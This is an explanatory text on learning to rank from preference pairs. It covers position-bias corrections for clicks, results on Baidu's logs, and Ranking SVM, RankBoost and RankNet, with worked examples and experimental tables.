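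A click with a p of 0.01 counts as 100 clicks, so a few clicks with small values of p can dominate training. A common fix, called clipping, sets a minimum for p, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. In simulations, overestimating small values of p did little harm, but underestimating them could make the ranker worse.

The simulations used human grades from Yahoo's ranking contest and generated clicks with p equal to 1 divided by the rank. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted ranker approached the performance of one trained on all the grades without noise. The unweighted ranker hardly improved with more clicks, although it did better than the weighted ranker when there were few.

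These simulations favour the correction because they generate clicks from the same model of user behaviour that the correction assumes. The live test, on a search engine for scientific articles, is better evidence. The researchers trained both rankers on about 7,200 clicks and compared them using users' clicks. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

### Results on Baidu's logs

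In 2022, the Chinese search engine Baidu released Baidu-ULTR, the first large public log on which researchers could test these corrections. It has over 1.2 billion search sessions with clicks, and expert grades for the results of about 7,000 queries. Baidu's researchers trained rankers with four standard corrections and found that, overall, none was significantly better than training on raw clicks.

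Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, had reasons to doubt that result. Randomly ordering the graded documents scored better than any of the original rankers. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful content, and the estimate of position bias had come from a software library instead of Baidu's data. They removed the placeholders, estimated the bias from the logs and repeated the comparison on about 1.8 million sessions.

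The corrections still brought little or no improvement in ranking for small neural networks that reranked results from precomputed features. A ranker with a correction designed for pairs did no better than the same ranker without it, and sometimes did worse. The choice of loss and features affected ranking much more than the corrections did.

The differences were larger for BERT models trained from scratch on the clicks. The table gives DCG (NDCG before normalization) over the top ten results. A pointwise loss treats each result separately, and a listwise loss treats the whole list together. The last column is for a method that learns position bias along with relevance and has a different version for each loss.

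| Loss | Raw clicks | Inverse weighting | Bias learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Listwise | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

The best model used raw clicks. Inverse weighting made both versions worse, and with the pointwise loss the score fell below 6.69, the score of a random order.

Four ways of estimating position bias gave similar answers, all showing that attention falls sharply down the page, so a lack of bias can't explain these results. The corrections also made the pointwise rerankers better at predicting clicks, but better click predictions did not lead to better agreement with the experts. Untuned BM25, a standard word-matching formula, beat all the click-trained models on the expert grades. Even click-trained models that had BM25 scores among their inputs ranked documents worse than BM25 alone.

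Hager and colleagues suggest several reasons. Users may want different pages from the ones experts consider relevant. The models learned from the ten results on a page, but the experts graded documents from the top thousand, many of which were probably much less relevant. Only 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Baidu's ranking was already strong, so a new ranker may have had little left to learn from users' clicks. The researchers could not determine which reason mattered most, and they limit their conclusions to this dataset.

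The first reason would help reconcile the Baidu results with the success on the scientific search engine, where users' clicks determined which ranker won. A correction could help a ranker give users what they click on without making its rankings agree more closely with expert grades.

Users may also behave in more complicated ways than these corrections assume, and *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) warns that the methods may then not work as expected. Baidu's data includes the height of each result and whether it is a video, image or advertisement, and one team in a 2023 contest reported better rankings after accounting for such features.

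Later work has continued to revise the corrections. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) tested propensity ratio scoring, among other methods, on 485,342 Baidu sessions. Propensity ratio scoring gives a pair more weight when the user probably saw the unclicked result. This addresses a weakness in pairing a click with every other candidate, since a user who never saw a result did not reject it. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) instead tries to make the ranking scores independent of exposure and trust biases.

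## Training with a margin: ordinal regression and Ranking SVM

Ranking SVM was one of the earliest methods for training a scoring function for search on preference pairs. It grew out of research on predicting grades and adapts the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes of examples with the widest possible gap.

### Grades as intervals on a line

In ordinal regression, a program predicts a label from an ordered scale, such as irrelevant, partially relevant and relevant. Ordinary classification ignores the order of the labels, while ordinary regression uses the distances between them, which the scale does not define.

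In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer treated a grade as a coarse measurement of a hidden number called the utility. The utility of an object x is a weighted sum of its features, U(x) = w·x, and boundaries divide the range of utilities into intervals, one for each grade. Statisticians already used such hidden variables, but with an assumed probability model. The later book chapter, *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression*, presents the method as needing no such assumption.

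Herbrich and colleagues measured error by the number of pairs in the wrong order. They showed that this turns ordinal regression into a classification problem, where the classifier predicts which of two objects has the higher grade. With a linear utility, object 1 ranks above object 2 exactly when w·(x₁ − x₂) is positive, so the classifier needs only the difference between the two feature vectors. For pages A and B in the four-page example, that difference is (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1).

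They also had a theoretical reason to look for a large margin, where the margin is the smallest difference in utility between the two objects in any training pair. If a function orders every training pair correctly, their bound on the probability that it misorders a new pair gets tighter as the margin grows.

The first test used 1,000 random points in a square. The true utility was 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), and the researchers added noise and divided the result into five grades. This utility isn't a weighted sum of the two coordinates, so they used a kernel, a function that replaces the dot product and lets an SVM learn curved functions. They trained on between 5 and 45 points, with 100 random samples of each size, and counted the pairs of remaining points that were ranked in the wrong order.

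The pairwise method needed far fewer examples than an SVM classifier that treated the five grades as unrelated classes. But support vector regression, which treated the grades as numbers, did almost as well as the pairwise method. Herbrich and colleagues attributed this to the settings they had chosen for the regression. The test shows that using the order of the grades helps, but it only weakly supports their claim that the pairwise method also outperforms regression.

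The second test used OHSUMED, a collection of 348,566 medical documents with graded results for 106 queries. The researchers used only the first query, about the effects of hormone replacement therapy on lipids, which had 107 graded documents. They trained on 6 to 24 of these and predicted the order of the rest. The pairwise method again beat the classifier, but the researchers reported no regression result. The features were the words in each document, so the learned weights could not rank results for another query.

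### The Ranking SVM problem

Joachims used features that describe the match between a query and a page, so one set of weights can serve every query. Ranking SVM chooses the weights w by solving this problem:

minimize ½ w·w + C × (the sum of ξ(i, j) over all preference pairs)

subject to, for every pair in which page i should rank above page j,

w·x(i) ≥ w·x(j) + 1 − ξ(i, j), with ξ(i, j) ≥ 0.

Each constraint requires the preferred page to score at least 1 higher than the other. The slack ξ(i, j) is the amount by which the pair may fall short of this margin. Without slack, the problem has no solution if the preferences contradict one another or if no weighted sum can satisfy them all.

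The term ½ w·w keeps the weights small. Doubling all the weights doubles every score difference, so a gap of 1 means little unless the size of the weights is limited. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a distance of 1/|w| between the two pages, measured in the direction of w, where |w| is the length of w. The shortest w that satisfies all the constraints therefore gives the widest margin. The developer chooses the constant C, which sets how heavily slack is penalized relative to the length of w.

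Moving w·x(j) to the left-hand side gives

w·(x(i) − x(j)) ≥ 1 − ξ(i, j).

An ordinary SVM classifier has the constraint y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ, where y is +1 or −1 for the two classes and b is a constant. This becomes the Ranking SVM constraint when x is the difference vector, y is +1 and b is 0. Ranking SVM doesn't need b because it would cancel in every score difference. Software for training a linear SVM can therefore train a ranker from difference vectors.

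The smallest slack that satisfies a constraint is max(0, 1 − d), where d is the score difference. This is the hinge loss, so Ranking SVM minimizes the total hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights.

### Solving the four-page example

The five preference pairs give five constraints on the two weights. With no slack, they are:

| Pair | Difference vector | Constraint | Score difference at (1.5, 0.5) |
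|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | (1, −1) | w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 | 1 |
| A above C | (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 | 2 |
| A above D | (2, 0) | 2w₁ ≥ 1 | 3 |
| B above C | (0, 2) | 2w₂ ≥ 1 | 1 |
| B above D | (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 | 2 |

The fourth constraint requires w₂ to be at least 0.5, and the first then requires w₁ to be at least 1.5. The shortest solution is w = (1.5, 0.5), which satisfies the other three constraints too. The pages score 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The earlier weights of (2, 1) satisfy every constraint and give the same ranking. Their margin is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, which is smaller than the shortest solution's margin of 1/√2.5 ≈ 0.63.

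Only the pairs A–B and B–C determine w, which is a weighted sum of their difference vectors: w = 1.5 × (1, −1) + 1 × (0, 2) = (1.5, 0.5). Removing the other three pairs would not change w. In an SVM, examples like A–B and B–C are called support vectors.

The method of Herbrich and colleagues would then add a boundary between each pair of neighbouring grades, halfway between the scores of the closest pages on either side. The boundary between grades 2 and 1 would be at 3, and the one between grades 1 and 0 at 2.

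With slack allowed, the result depends on C:

| C | Weights | Score difference, A minus B | Slack on A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

At C = 1, allowing some slack adds less to the objective than making w₁ larger, though the ranking is still correct. At C = 0.5, A and B tie. A small C can thus leave a preference unsatisfied in exchange for smaller weights, which is useful when the preference may be noise. Developers usually try several values of C and keep the one that works best on held-out data.

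### What Joachims changed

Herbrich and colleagues put all objects on one scale, so any two objects with different grades form a pair. Joachims formed pairs only within a query. He noted that two documents with identical feature vectors can deserve very different ranks if they answer different queries.

Suppose page B, with features (1, 2), ranks second for its query, and another page with the same features ranks first for a different query. If the developer pooled the two rankings, the other page would have to score at least 1 higher than B. But their difference vector is (0, 0), so their scores are equal and the slack is at least 1 whatever the weights. Forming pairs only within a query avoids this impossible constraint.

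This choice also limits what a linear ranker can learn. A feature with the same value for all of a query's pages, such as the number of words in the query, is zero in every difference vector. Training therefore can't find a useful weight for it, though the weight wouldn't affect the ranking for that query anyway.

Joachims also left out the grade boundaries, because a search engine only needs to sort its results. The method doesn't require a complete ranking for each query, since each preference adds one constraint. The five pairs that his click rule extracted from the "support vector machine" search add five constraints, and pages outside those pairs add none.

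Clicks don't provide the labels needed to train a classifier to separate relevant from non-relevant pages, which would have been a simpler approach. Even with expert labels, most pages would be non-relevant, so a classifier could achieve high accuracy by labeling every page non-relevant, which would be useless for ranking.

Joachims connected wrong pairs to average precision, a common measure in search. To calculate it, take the share of relevant pages among the results down to each relevant page, then average these shares. With R relevant pages and Q wrong pairs, average precision is at least

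(√1 + √2 + … + √R)² / (R × (Q + R(R + 1)/2)).

For two relevant pages and three wrong pairs, the lower bound on average precision is 0.49. Ranking the relevant pages second and fourth gives three wrong pairs and an average precision of 0.50. Each wrong pair has a slack of at least 1, so keeping the total slack low also keeps the number of wrong pairs, Q, low and the bound high.

### The Striver experiments

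Joachims tested Ranking SVM on Striver, a search engine that sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, AltaVista and HotBot. Striver collected up to 100 links from each, ranked the combined links with its own scoring function and showed the user the top 50. This function used 38 features based on the five engines' rankings, three that compared the query with the page's URL or summary, and about 20,000 that described the page, such as its domain and the length of its URL.

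For the offline experiment, Joachims used Striver for all his own searches during October 2001 and recorded 112 queries with at least one click. He derived preference pairs from the clicks using his click rule and added random pairs to stabilize training. He trained on some of the queries and counted the misordered pairs in the rest. As the number of training queries rose to 80, the test error fell to around 10%.

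Google and MSNSearch made substantially more errors on the same pairs, but the comparison was biased against them. Striver had shown their results mixed into one list, and the click rule produces only pairs that contradict the order shown. The experiment shows that Ranking SVM could learn regularities in one person's clicks and predict preferences for new queries, but it can't show whether the new rankings were better to use.

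Joachims tested that with about 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund. He opened Striver to them on October 31, 2001, and by November 20 had 260 queries with clicks for training. From then until December 2, Striver compared the trained ranker with one of three others on each query by mixing their results into a single list and counting clicks. The third, Toprank, used no learning. It listed the links that any of the five engines had ranked first, then those ranked second, and so on.

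| Learned ranker compared with | More clicks | Fewer clicks | Equal clicks | No clicks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 88 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 52 |

All three differences were statistically significant at the 95% level. The similarity between the query and the page's summary got the largest weight, 0.60, and a place in Google's top ten got 0.48. Pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, also got a positive weight, which makes sense because many of the group's queries were for scientific material.

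A few hundred queries were enough to adapt a ranker to one group of users, without anyone grading a page or setting the weights by hand. Joachims limited his conclusion about Google to these users and saw the result as an argument for personalized search. A group with more varied interests might have gained less.

The comparison with Google also doesn't isolate the effect of training. Striver could use Google's ranking along with four others, so it might have won by combining them. Toprank is a better baseline because it had the same five sources, and the learned ranker still won by 21 queries to 9. But no other learning method was trained on the same clicks, so the experiment can't show that a pairwise loss was better than another kind. The significance test treats the queries as independent, although about 20 people supplied them all and some may have searched much more than others.

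### Training on many pairs

If two grades are equally common, the n pages for one query form n²/4 pairs. SVM-Light, the first software for Ranking SVM, built a difference vector for each pair. In *Training Linear SVMs in Linear Time*, Joachims (2006) found that SVM-Light could not handle more than about 4,000 examples when all of them were on one scale. Click data is easier to handle because users click only a few results per query, so the number of pairs grows in proportion to the number of queries.

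Joachims's faster method never lists the pairs. Many difference vectors contain the same page, so the method rewrites their sum as a sum over pages. It multiplies each page's feature vector by the number of pairs in which that page is preferred minus the number in which the other page is preferred, counting only pairs with a score difference below 1. After sorting the pages by score, the program can find these counts in one pass per grade. Training time grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of pages. Training took 304 seconds on 804,414 news articles with two almost equally common labels, which form about 160 billion pairs.

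Slow training also affected judgments of how well Ranking SVM worked. The researchers who ran the baseline tests for LETOR, the package of shared test data, had stopped SVM-Light after 5,000 iterations to save time. In *Efficient algorithms for ranking with SVMs*, Chapelle and Keerthi (2009) let training finish and developed two faster methods, the second of which also used sorting. They tested these methods on OHSUMED and on TD2004, a set of 75 web queries with nearly 1,000 pages each. The training times below are totals for five splits of the data, and NDCG covers the top ten results.

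| Training method | OHSUMED time | OHSUMED NDCG | TD2004 time | TD2004 NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM-Light, 5,000 iterations | 5,235 s | 0.384 | 44,740 s | 0.256 |
| SVM-Light, complete | 81,097 s | 0.454 | 115,675 s | 0.308 |
| Faster method, all pairs | 9.6 s | 0.454 | 42.8 s | 0.311 |
| Faster method, sorting | 1.5 s | 0.454 | 9.9 s | 0.311 |

The faster methods squared the hinge loss, which made almost no difference to NDCG. These runs used values of C chosen for their test results, which Chapelle and Keerthi acknowledged was improper. With the C values from the LETOR baselines, stopping early still reduced NDCG on OHSUMED from 0.442 to 0.414. Complete training moved Ranking SVM from near the bottom of the published OHSUMED results to the top. However, OHSUMED has only 106 queries, so Ranking SVM's lead could easily be due to chance.

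### Weighting queries and pairs

The standard objective weights every pair equally, so queries with more pairs have more influence. A query with 50 relevant and 50 non-relevant pages produces 2,500 pairs, while one with a single relevant page among 100 produces 99. The first query counts about 25 times as much, although users may search for both equally often. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2006), in *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval*, identified this as one of two problems with using Ranking SVM for search. The other is that the objective doesn't give extra importance to the top of the list.

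Dividing each query's loss by its number of pairs gives all queries equal weight. A developer can emphasize the top of the ranking by weighting each pair by the DCG lost when its two pages swap places in the ideal order. In the four-page example, swapping A and B lowers DCG by 0.74, while swapping B and C lowers it by 0.13.

Chapelle and Keerthi describe two ways to apply such weights. One multiplies the pair's loss by the weight, and the other requires a larger score difference. Either can slow training, because the sorting shortcut doesn't work when every pair can have a different weight. Weighting whole queries avoids this problem.

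### Comparing pages with thresholds

When the data consists of grades, a developer can avoid pairs by learning the grade boundaries along with the weights. Shashua and Levin, in *Ranking with Large Margin Principle*, compared each example with the boundaries next to its grade instead of with other examples. For 1,000 pages spread evenly over five grades, this method takes 1,600 constraints, while comparing every pair of pages with different grades takes 400,000.

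Shashua and Levin tested the approach on EachMovie, a collection of 2.8 million film ratings on a six-point scale. To predict one person's ratings, they used other people's ratings of the same films as features. Their predictions were off by about 0.7 points on average, compared with 1.25 for PRank, an earlier threshold method that did not try to maximize a margin. They also tried to run the pairwise method of Herbrich and colleagues, but it needed too much computation.

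Their boundaries could come out in the wrong order. In *New Approaches to Support Vector Ordinal Regression*, Chu and Keerthi (2005) found an example in data on 24 students' course grades, where the upper boundary was at −0.15 and the lower one at 0.01. Their first solution adds constraints that keep the boundaries in order. Their second uses examples of every grade to set each boundary, which they proved gives the correct order without extra constraints.

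On eight datasets with ten grades each, both versions predicted the exact grade more often than support vector regression with rounded outputs. The version that used examples from every grade to set each boundary also had the smallest average error on seven of the eight. Chu and Keerthi did not test a pairwise method, so the results don't show how much accuracy, if any, a developer loses by avoiding pairs.

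Threshold methods predict a grade as well as an order, but they need grades for training and can't learn directly from preference pairs. They also use the same boundaries for all queries, so two pages with identical features must get the same grade, even if one is the best answer to its query and the other is a poor answer to a different one. Joachims avoided this problem by forming pairs within a query.

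## Training by boosting: RankBoost

Ranking SVM solves for all its weights at once, whereas RankBoost builds a scoring function in rounds, adding one simple ranking each time. This approach, called boosting, can combine many rules into one accurate rule even if each is only slightly better than guessing. Freund and colleagues adapted RankBoost from AdaBoost, a boosting method for classification.

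### Combining weak rankings

RankBoost combines a set of existing rankings into one. To recommend films to one viewer, for example, it uses the rankings of other viewers. The existing rankings can contain ties and omit items, such as films a viewer hasn't seen, but the combined ranking has to score every item.

The feedback is a set of preference pairs, each weighted by its importance or the strength of the evidence for it. The weights add up to 1, and the pairs may contradict one another. RankBoost is designed to minimize the ranking loss, which is the total weight of the pairs in the wrong order.

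In each round, a procedure called the weak learner supplies a weak ranking, h. Freund and colleagues used weak rankings with only two levels. Each uses a threshold on one of the existing rankings, giving 1 to the items above the threshold and 0 to the other items in that ranking. Items that the existing ranking skips all get the same default value, 0 or 1. The thresholds depend only on the order of the items, so it doesn't matter if two viewers use different parts of the rating scale.

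Each round has four steps:

1. For each candidate h, calculate r, the total weight of the pairs it orders correctly minus the total weight of those it gets wrong. Ties count as zero.
2. Choose the h with the largest r, ignoring the sign.
3. Give it the coefficient α = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).
4. Multiply each pair's weight by exp(−α × (h(preferred item) − h(other item))), then divide all the weights by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.

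When α is positive, the fourth step lowers the weight of correctly ordered pairs and raises the weight of misordered ones, so later rounds focus on the pairs that are still hard to order. If r is negative, α is too, which reverses the weak ranking. After T rounds, an item's score is H(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x).

### Two rounds on the four-page example

The pages' two features provide the existing rankings, and each of the five pairs starts with a weight of 0.2. The weak ranking "first feature above 1.5" gives 1 to A and 0 to the other pages. It orders A's three pairs correctly and ties the other two, so r is 0.6. The other thresholds give an r of 0.4 or less. The coefficient is ½ ln(1.6/0.4) = 0.693, and multiplying by exp(−0.693) halves the weights of A's pairs. The weights now add up to 0.7, which is Z for the first round.

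In the second round, all four possible thresholds tie with an r of 3/7, or about 0.43. If the weak learner picks "second feature above 1.5", which gives 1 to B only, the coefficient is ½ ln(2.5) ≈ 0.458.

| Pair | Weight in round 1 | Order in round 1 | Weight in round 2 | Order in round 2 | Final score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.20 | right | 0.14 | wrong | 0.235 |
| A above C | 0.20 | right | 0.14 | tie | 0.693 |
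| A above D | 0.20 | right | 0.14 | tie | 0.693 |
| B above C | 0.20 | tie | 0.29 | right | 0.458 |
| B above D | 0.20 | tie | 0.29 | right | 0.458 |

A scores 0.693, B scores 0.458, and C and D score 0, so all five pairs are in order. The second weak ranking puts B above A, but its coefficient is too small to reverse the first. Any of the other three choices in round two would have left at least one pair tied.

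### A bound on the ranking loss

Freund and colleagues proved that the ranking loss on the training pairs is at most the product of the Z values from all the rounds. Let d be a pair's final score difference. Over T rounds, the updates multiply the pair's starting weight by exp(−d) and divide it by Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T. The final weights add up to 1, so

the sum over all pairs of (starting weight × exp(−d)) = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T.

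For a wrong or tied pair, d is zero or negative, so exp(−d) is at least 1 and the pair adds at least its starting weight to the sum. The other pairs add positive amounts, so the total starting weight of the wrong and tied pairs can't exceed the product.

In the example, the product is 0.70 × 0.873 = 0.61, although the actual loss is already zero. The bound becomes useful over many rounds. With this formula for α, Z is at most √(1 − r²), so if the weak ranking in every round has an r of at least 0.2, the bound falls to 0.13 or less after 100 rounds.

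This α minimizes an upper bound on Z, not Z itself. For weak rankings with two levels, the α that minimizes Z is ½ ln(weight of correct pairs / weight of wrong pairs), which would be infinite in round one of the example because no pair is wrong.

Low loss on the training pairs doesn't guarantee low loss on new ones. Freund and colleagues also bounded the gap between these two losses when the good and bad items are sampled independently. The pairs are not independent, because two good items and two bad ones form four pairs, with each item appearing in two of them. The bound therefore depends on the number of items rather than pairs, and gets looser as the number of rounds grows.

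### Avoiding the list of pairs

Testing every threshold against every pair would be slow. The program can instead compute one total per item, as in Joachims's faster method for Ranking SVM. Here, an item's total is the weight of the pairs in which it is preferred minus the weight of its other pairs. In round one of the example, the totals are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and −0.4 each for C and D. A weak ranking's r is the sum of the totals of the items it scores as 1, so one pass down each existing ranking is enough to test all its thresholds.

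When there are only two grades, such as relevant and non-relevant, RankBoost doesn't need to store the pairs. The factor exp(−d) splits into one factor for each item, so a pair's weight is always the product of two item weights. For 100 relevant pages and 900 non-relevant ones, the program updates 1,000 item weights instead of 90,000 pair weights.

### The link with AdaBoost

The same factoring connects RankBoost with AdaBoost. Let F₊ be the sum of exp(−score) over the relevant items and F₋ the sum of exp(score) over the non-relevant ones. With equal pair weights, RankBoost minimizes the product F₊ × F₋, while AdaBoost, trained to classify the same items, minimizes the sum F₊ + F₋.

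Adding a constant to every score changes the sum F₊ + F₋ but not the ranking or the product F₊F₋. For example, if F₊ is 1 and F₋ is 4, the product is 4 and the sum is 5. The right constant makes F₊ and F₋ both equal to 2, which lowers the sum to 4, the minimum for that product. So if AdaBoost can adjust the constant, minimizing the sum also minimizes the product.

Rudin and Schapire (2009), in *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost*, proved that AdaBoost and RankBoost eventually put the same share of training pairs in the right order. The result holds if AdaBoost's weak classifiers include one that gives every item the same output, and if no relevant item ends up tied with a non-relevant one. It helps explain why earlier researchers had found that AdaBoost, which was designed to classify, also ranked well.

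For a single list with two grades, forming pairs brings no lasting advantage on the training data under this loss. The proof doesn't cover new data or training that stops early, and Rudin and Schapire found that RankBoost tends to converge faster for ranking. The proof also doesn't apply directly to web search, where pairs compare documents within a query, because one constant can't balance F₊ and F₋ for every query.

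Rudin and Schapire also gave a reason to prefer large margins, as Herbrich and colleagues had done for their own method. They measured the margin after scaling the coefficients to add up to 1. In the four-page example, the margin is 0.20 after two rounds, while coefficients of 2/3 and 1/3 would give 0.33. More rounds don't always close such a gap. In one constructed case, RankBoost converges to a margin of 1/3 although 3/8 is possible. Rudin and Schapire designed a variant that reaches the largest margin under certain conditions.

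### Combining web searches

Freund and colleagues first tested RankBoost on finding the homepages of machine-learning researchers and universities. They had 16 search templates for researchers and 22 for universities, each of which turned a name into a query for the search engine AltaVista. One template added "machine" and "learning" to a researcher's name. Each template returned up to 30 links, and RankBoost learned to combine the lists. The tests covered 210 researchers and 290 universities for which at least one template had found the right page.

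The table shows how often the right page appeared in the top results. The average rank counts a missing page as 31st.

| Ranking | First | Top 10 | Top 30 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: RankBoost | 102 | 184 | 202 | 4.38 |
| Researchers: template with most first places | 117 | 167 | 181 | 6.80 |
| Researchers: template with most in top 10 | 112 | 179 | 187 | 5.33 |
| Universities: RankBoost | 95 | 215 | 263 | 7.74 |
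| Universities: best template | 112 | 221 | 247 | 8.17 |

RankBoost ranked more of the right pages in the top 30, but the best single template put the right page first more often, which matters in a search for one homepage. But the comparison favours the templates, because Freund and colleagues picked the best ones using the test results, while RankBoost used only the training data. For universities, one template was best at every cutoff, and the researchers acknowledged that anyone who had found it would not need RankBoost.

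They also tried requiring the coefficients of each weak ranking to add up to a positive number, so that a higher place on a template's list could never lower a page's score. This increased training error but reduced test error. With this restriction, the exact formula for α did no better than the approximate one, although it had taken almost ten times as long to run.

### Recommending films

The second test used the EachMovie ratings, with 61,625 viewers and 1,628 films. For each target viewer, RankBoost trained on half of the films that viewer had rated and ranked the other half. The rankings it combined came from other viewers. Freund and colleagues compared it with three methods:

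- Regression predicted the target's ratings as a weighted sum of other viewers' ratings.
- Nearest neighbour found the one viewer whose order was most like the target's and used that viewer's ranking.
- Vector similarity started from the target's average rating and added the amounts by which other viewers rated a film above or below their own averages, giving more weight to viewers with similar ratings.

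The researchers measured the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order and three aspects of where the target's favourite films appeared. RankBoost clearly beat regression and nearest neighbour on all four measures. Regression ordered pairs little better than chance. Nearest neighbour was worse than chance at placing a favourite near the top, partly because it sometimes gave high default scores to films the neighbour had not seen.

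Vector similarity came much closer to RankBoost. It nearly matched RankBoost when there were only 100 or 200 other viewers to learn from. When the target viewer had rated at most 40 films, it did better than RankBoost on three measures and practically tied on the fourth. RankBoost learns a separate function for each target, and someone who has rated 20 films provides only 10 for training, or at most 45 pairs. With more ratings from the target, RankBoost outperformed vector similarity, which did about as well as nearest neighbour on most measures above 100 films.

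Freund and colleagues thought the results supported using relative preferences instead of absolute scores. However, they noted that RankBoost's lead over regression could come from boosting, and that regression may have overfitted. To help separate these explanations, they suggested rescaling every viewer's ratings to the same average and spread before running regression. Vector similarity does part of this by subtracting each viewer's average. Its strong results suggest that numerical ratings can work well when a method allows for differences between viewers.

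### Ranking parses

RankBoost also gave language researchers a way to choose among several outputs for the same input, as reward models now do for language models. In 2000, Michael Collins applied boosting to parsing, the task of finding a sentence's grammatical structure. An existing parser produced several possible trees for each sentence, and a second model reranked them. The reranker could use any property of a whole tree, whereas adding a new feature to the original parser often meant redesigning how it built trees.

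Collins and Koo (2005) describe the method in full in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*. They trained on about 36,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with an average of 27 candidate trees each. Each preference pair ranked the tree closest to the human annotation above one of the others, so 27 trees gave 26 pairs instead of the 351 possible. They weighted each pair by how much worse the other tree was, which worked slightly better than equal weights.

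The score began with the original parser's log probability for the tree, and boosting added features from a pool of more than 500,000. Most were yes-or-no, such as whether the tree contained a particular grammar rule. Collins and Koo used the exact formula for α and added a small constant to the weights of the correct and wrong pairs to prevent infinite coefficients.

Most features appear in few trees, so each round changes the weights of only a few pairs. Collins and Koo updated only the affected totals, which let them run 100,000 rounds with about as much computation as 37 passes through the training data. The final model used 11,673 features.

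On the test sentences, reranking raised the F-measure, which combines precision and recall for the phrases in a tree, from 88.2% to 89.75%, reducing the error by about 13%. Eugene Charniak's 2000 parser used similar features and was almost as accurate without reranking, so much of the gain may have come from the features.

### Ranking sentences by human ratings

Walker, Rambow and Rogati (2001) used RankBoost in *SPoT* to choose how a spoken travel-booking system words what it says. For example, the system has to confirm that the caller is flying from Newark to Dallas on September 1 and ask for a departure time. SPoT generated up to 20 ways to do this by combining clauses at random, then ranked them.

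Two judges rated 1,868 candidates for 100 such turns on a scale from 1 to 5. Walker and colleagues averaged the ratings and used them to form pairs of candidates within each turn, with at most 190 pairs for 20 candidates. For the Newark example, a single question that included all the details got a 5, while a version that began with two fragments, "Leaving in September. Leaving on the 1st.", got a 2.

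RankBoost selected from 3,291 features of the sentence structure, and its rules are easy to read. If a candidate has at least two pronouns, counting implied ones, one rule lowers its score by 0.85. Another rule subtracts a further 0.34 if it has at least three.

SPoT's choices received an average rating of 4.56 on turns left out of training, compared with 4.82 for the best available candidates and 2.76 for random choices. These ratings came from the same two judges who supplied the training data, so Walker and colleagues also asked 60 other people to evaluate the output. They found no statistically significant difference between SPoT's choices and the judges' favourites, or between SPoT and templates that developers had refined by hand over a long period. This does not prove they were equally good, but collecting SPoT's training ratings took only about three person-days.

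## Training with the logistic loss: RankNet

RankNet uses gradient descent to train a scoring function on preference pairs. Burges and colleagues designed it for Microsoft's web search, where a ranker must learn from millions of pairs and score pages quickly for every query. Their scoring function was a neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The network can represent far more functions than a single weighted sum, and it often scores new pages faster than an SVM with a kernel. The loss works with any scoring function whose output changes smoothly with its weights.

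### From a score difference to a loss

For each pair of pages i and j, the developer sets a target t, the desired probability that i should rank above j. If an assessor gave i the higher grade, t is 1. The network scores both pages, and the logistic function turns the score difference d = s(i) − s(j) into the model's own probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and this probability, which is lowest when the two are equal:

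loss = −t log P − (1 − t) log(1 − P).

Replacing P with its formula gives

loss = (1 − t)d + log(1 + exp(−d)).

When t is 1, the first term disappears and leaves log(1 + exp(−d)), the pairwise logistic loss. Burges points out that this loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. Training therefore keeps pushing the pages' scores apart, much as the margin does in Ranking SVM.

Researchers still use this formula. *Learning to Rank for Selected Configuration Interaction* (2026) applies it in quantum chemistry to rank the components of a quantum state by the size of their coefficients. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward models.

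### Ties and uncertain preferences

Ranking SVM and RankBoost don't use pairs of pages with the same grade. RankNet can include them with a target of 0.5, which makes the loss d/2 + log(1 + exp(−d)). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction, so training moves the two scores closer together. In the four-page example, C and D would become a sixth pair.

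Burges and colleagues used artificial data to test whether training on ties helps. They made lists of 50 random feature vectors and used a random polynomial to grade the vectors on six levels. They then trained networks with and without the ties, which made up about a sixth of all pairs.

| Training vectors | Pairs without ties | Correct order, without ties | Correct order, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
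| 100 | 2,060 | 59.5% | 59.6% |
| 500 | 10,282 | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| 1,000 | 20,452 | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 | 101,858 | 69.0% | 68.8% |

Ties made almost no difference on these data. They might matter more when most pages share a grade, but this experiment didn't cover that case.

The target can also be any other probability. If three of four judges prefer A to B, the developer can set t to 0.75, and the loss is lowest at a score difference of log 3, or about 1.10. When the target is 0 or 1, no finite score difference minimizes the loss, which is why scaling up the weights kept lowering it in the four-page example. Burges and colleagues suggested measuring targets from judges' preferences but used only 0 and 1 in their search test. *Rank-smoothed Pairwise Learning In Perceptual Quality Assessment* (2020) describes RankNet training on measured shares of preferences.

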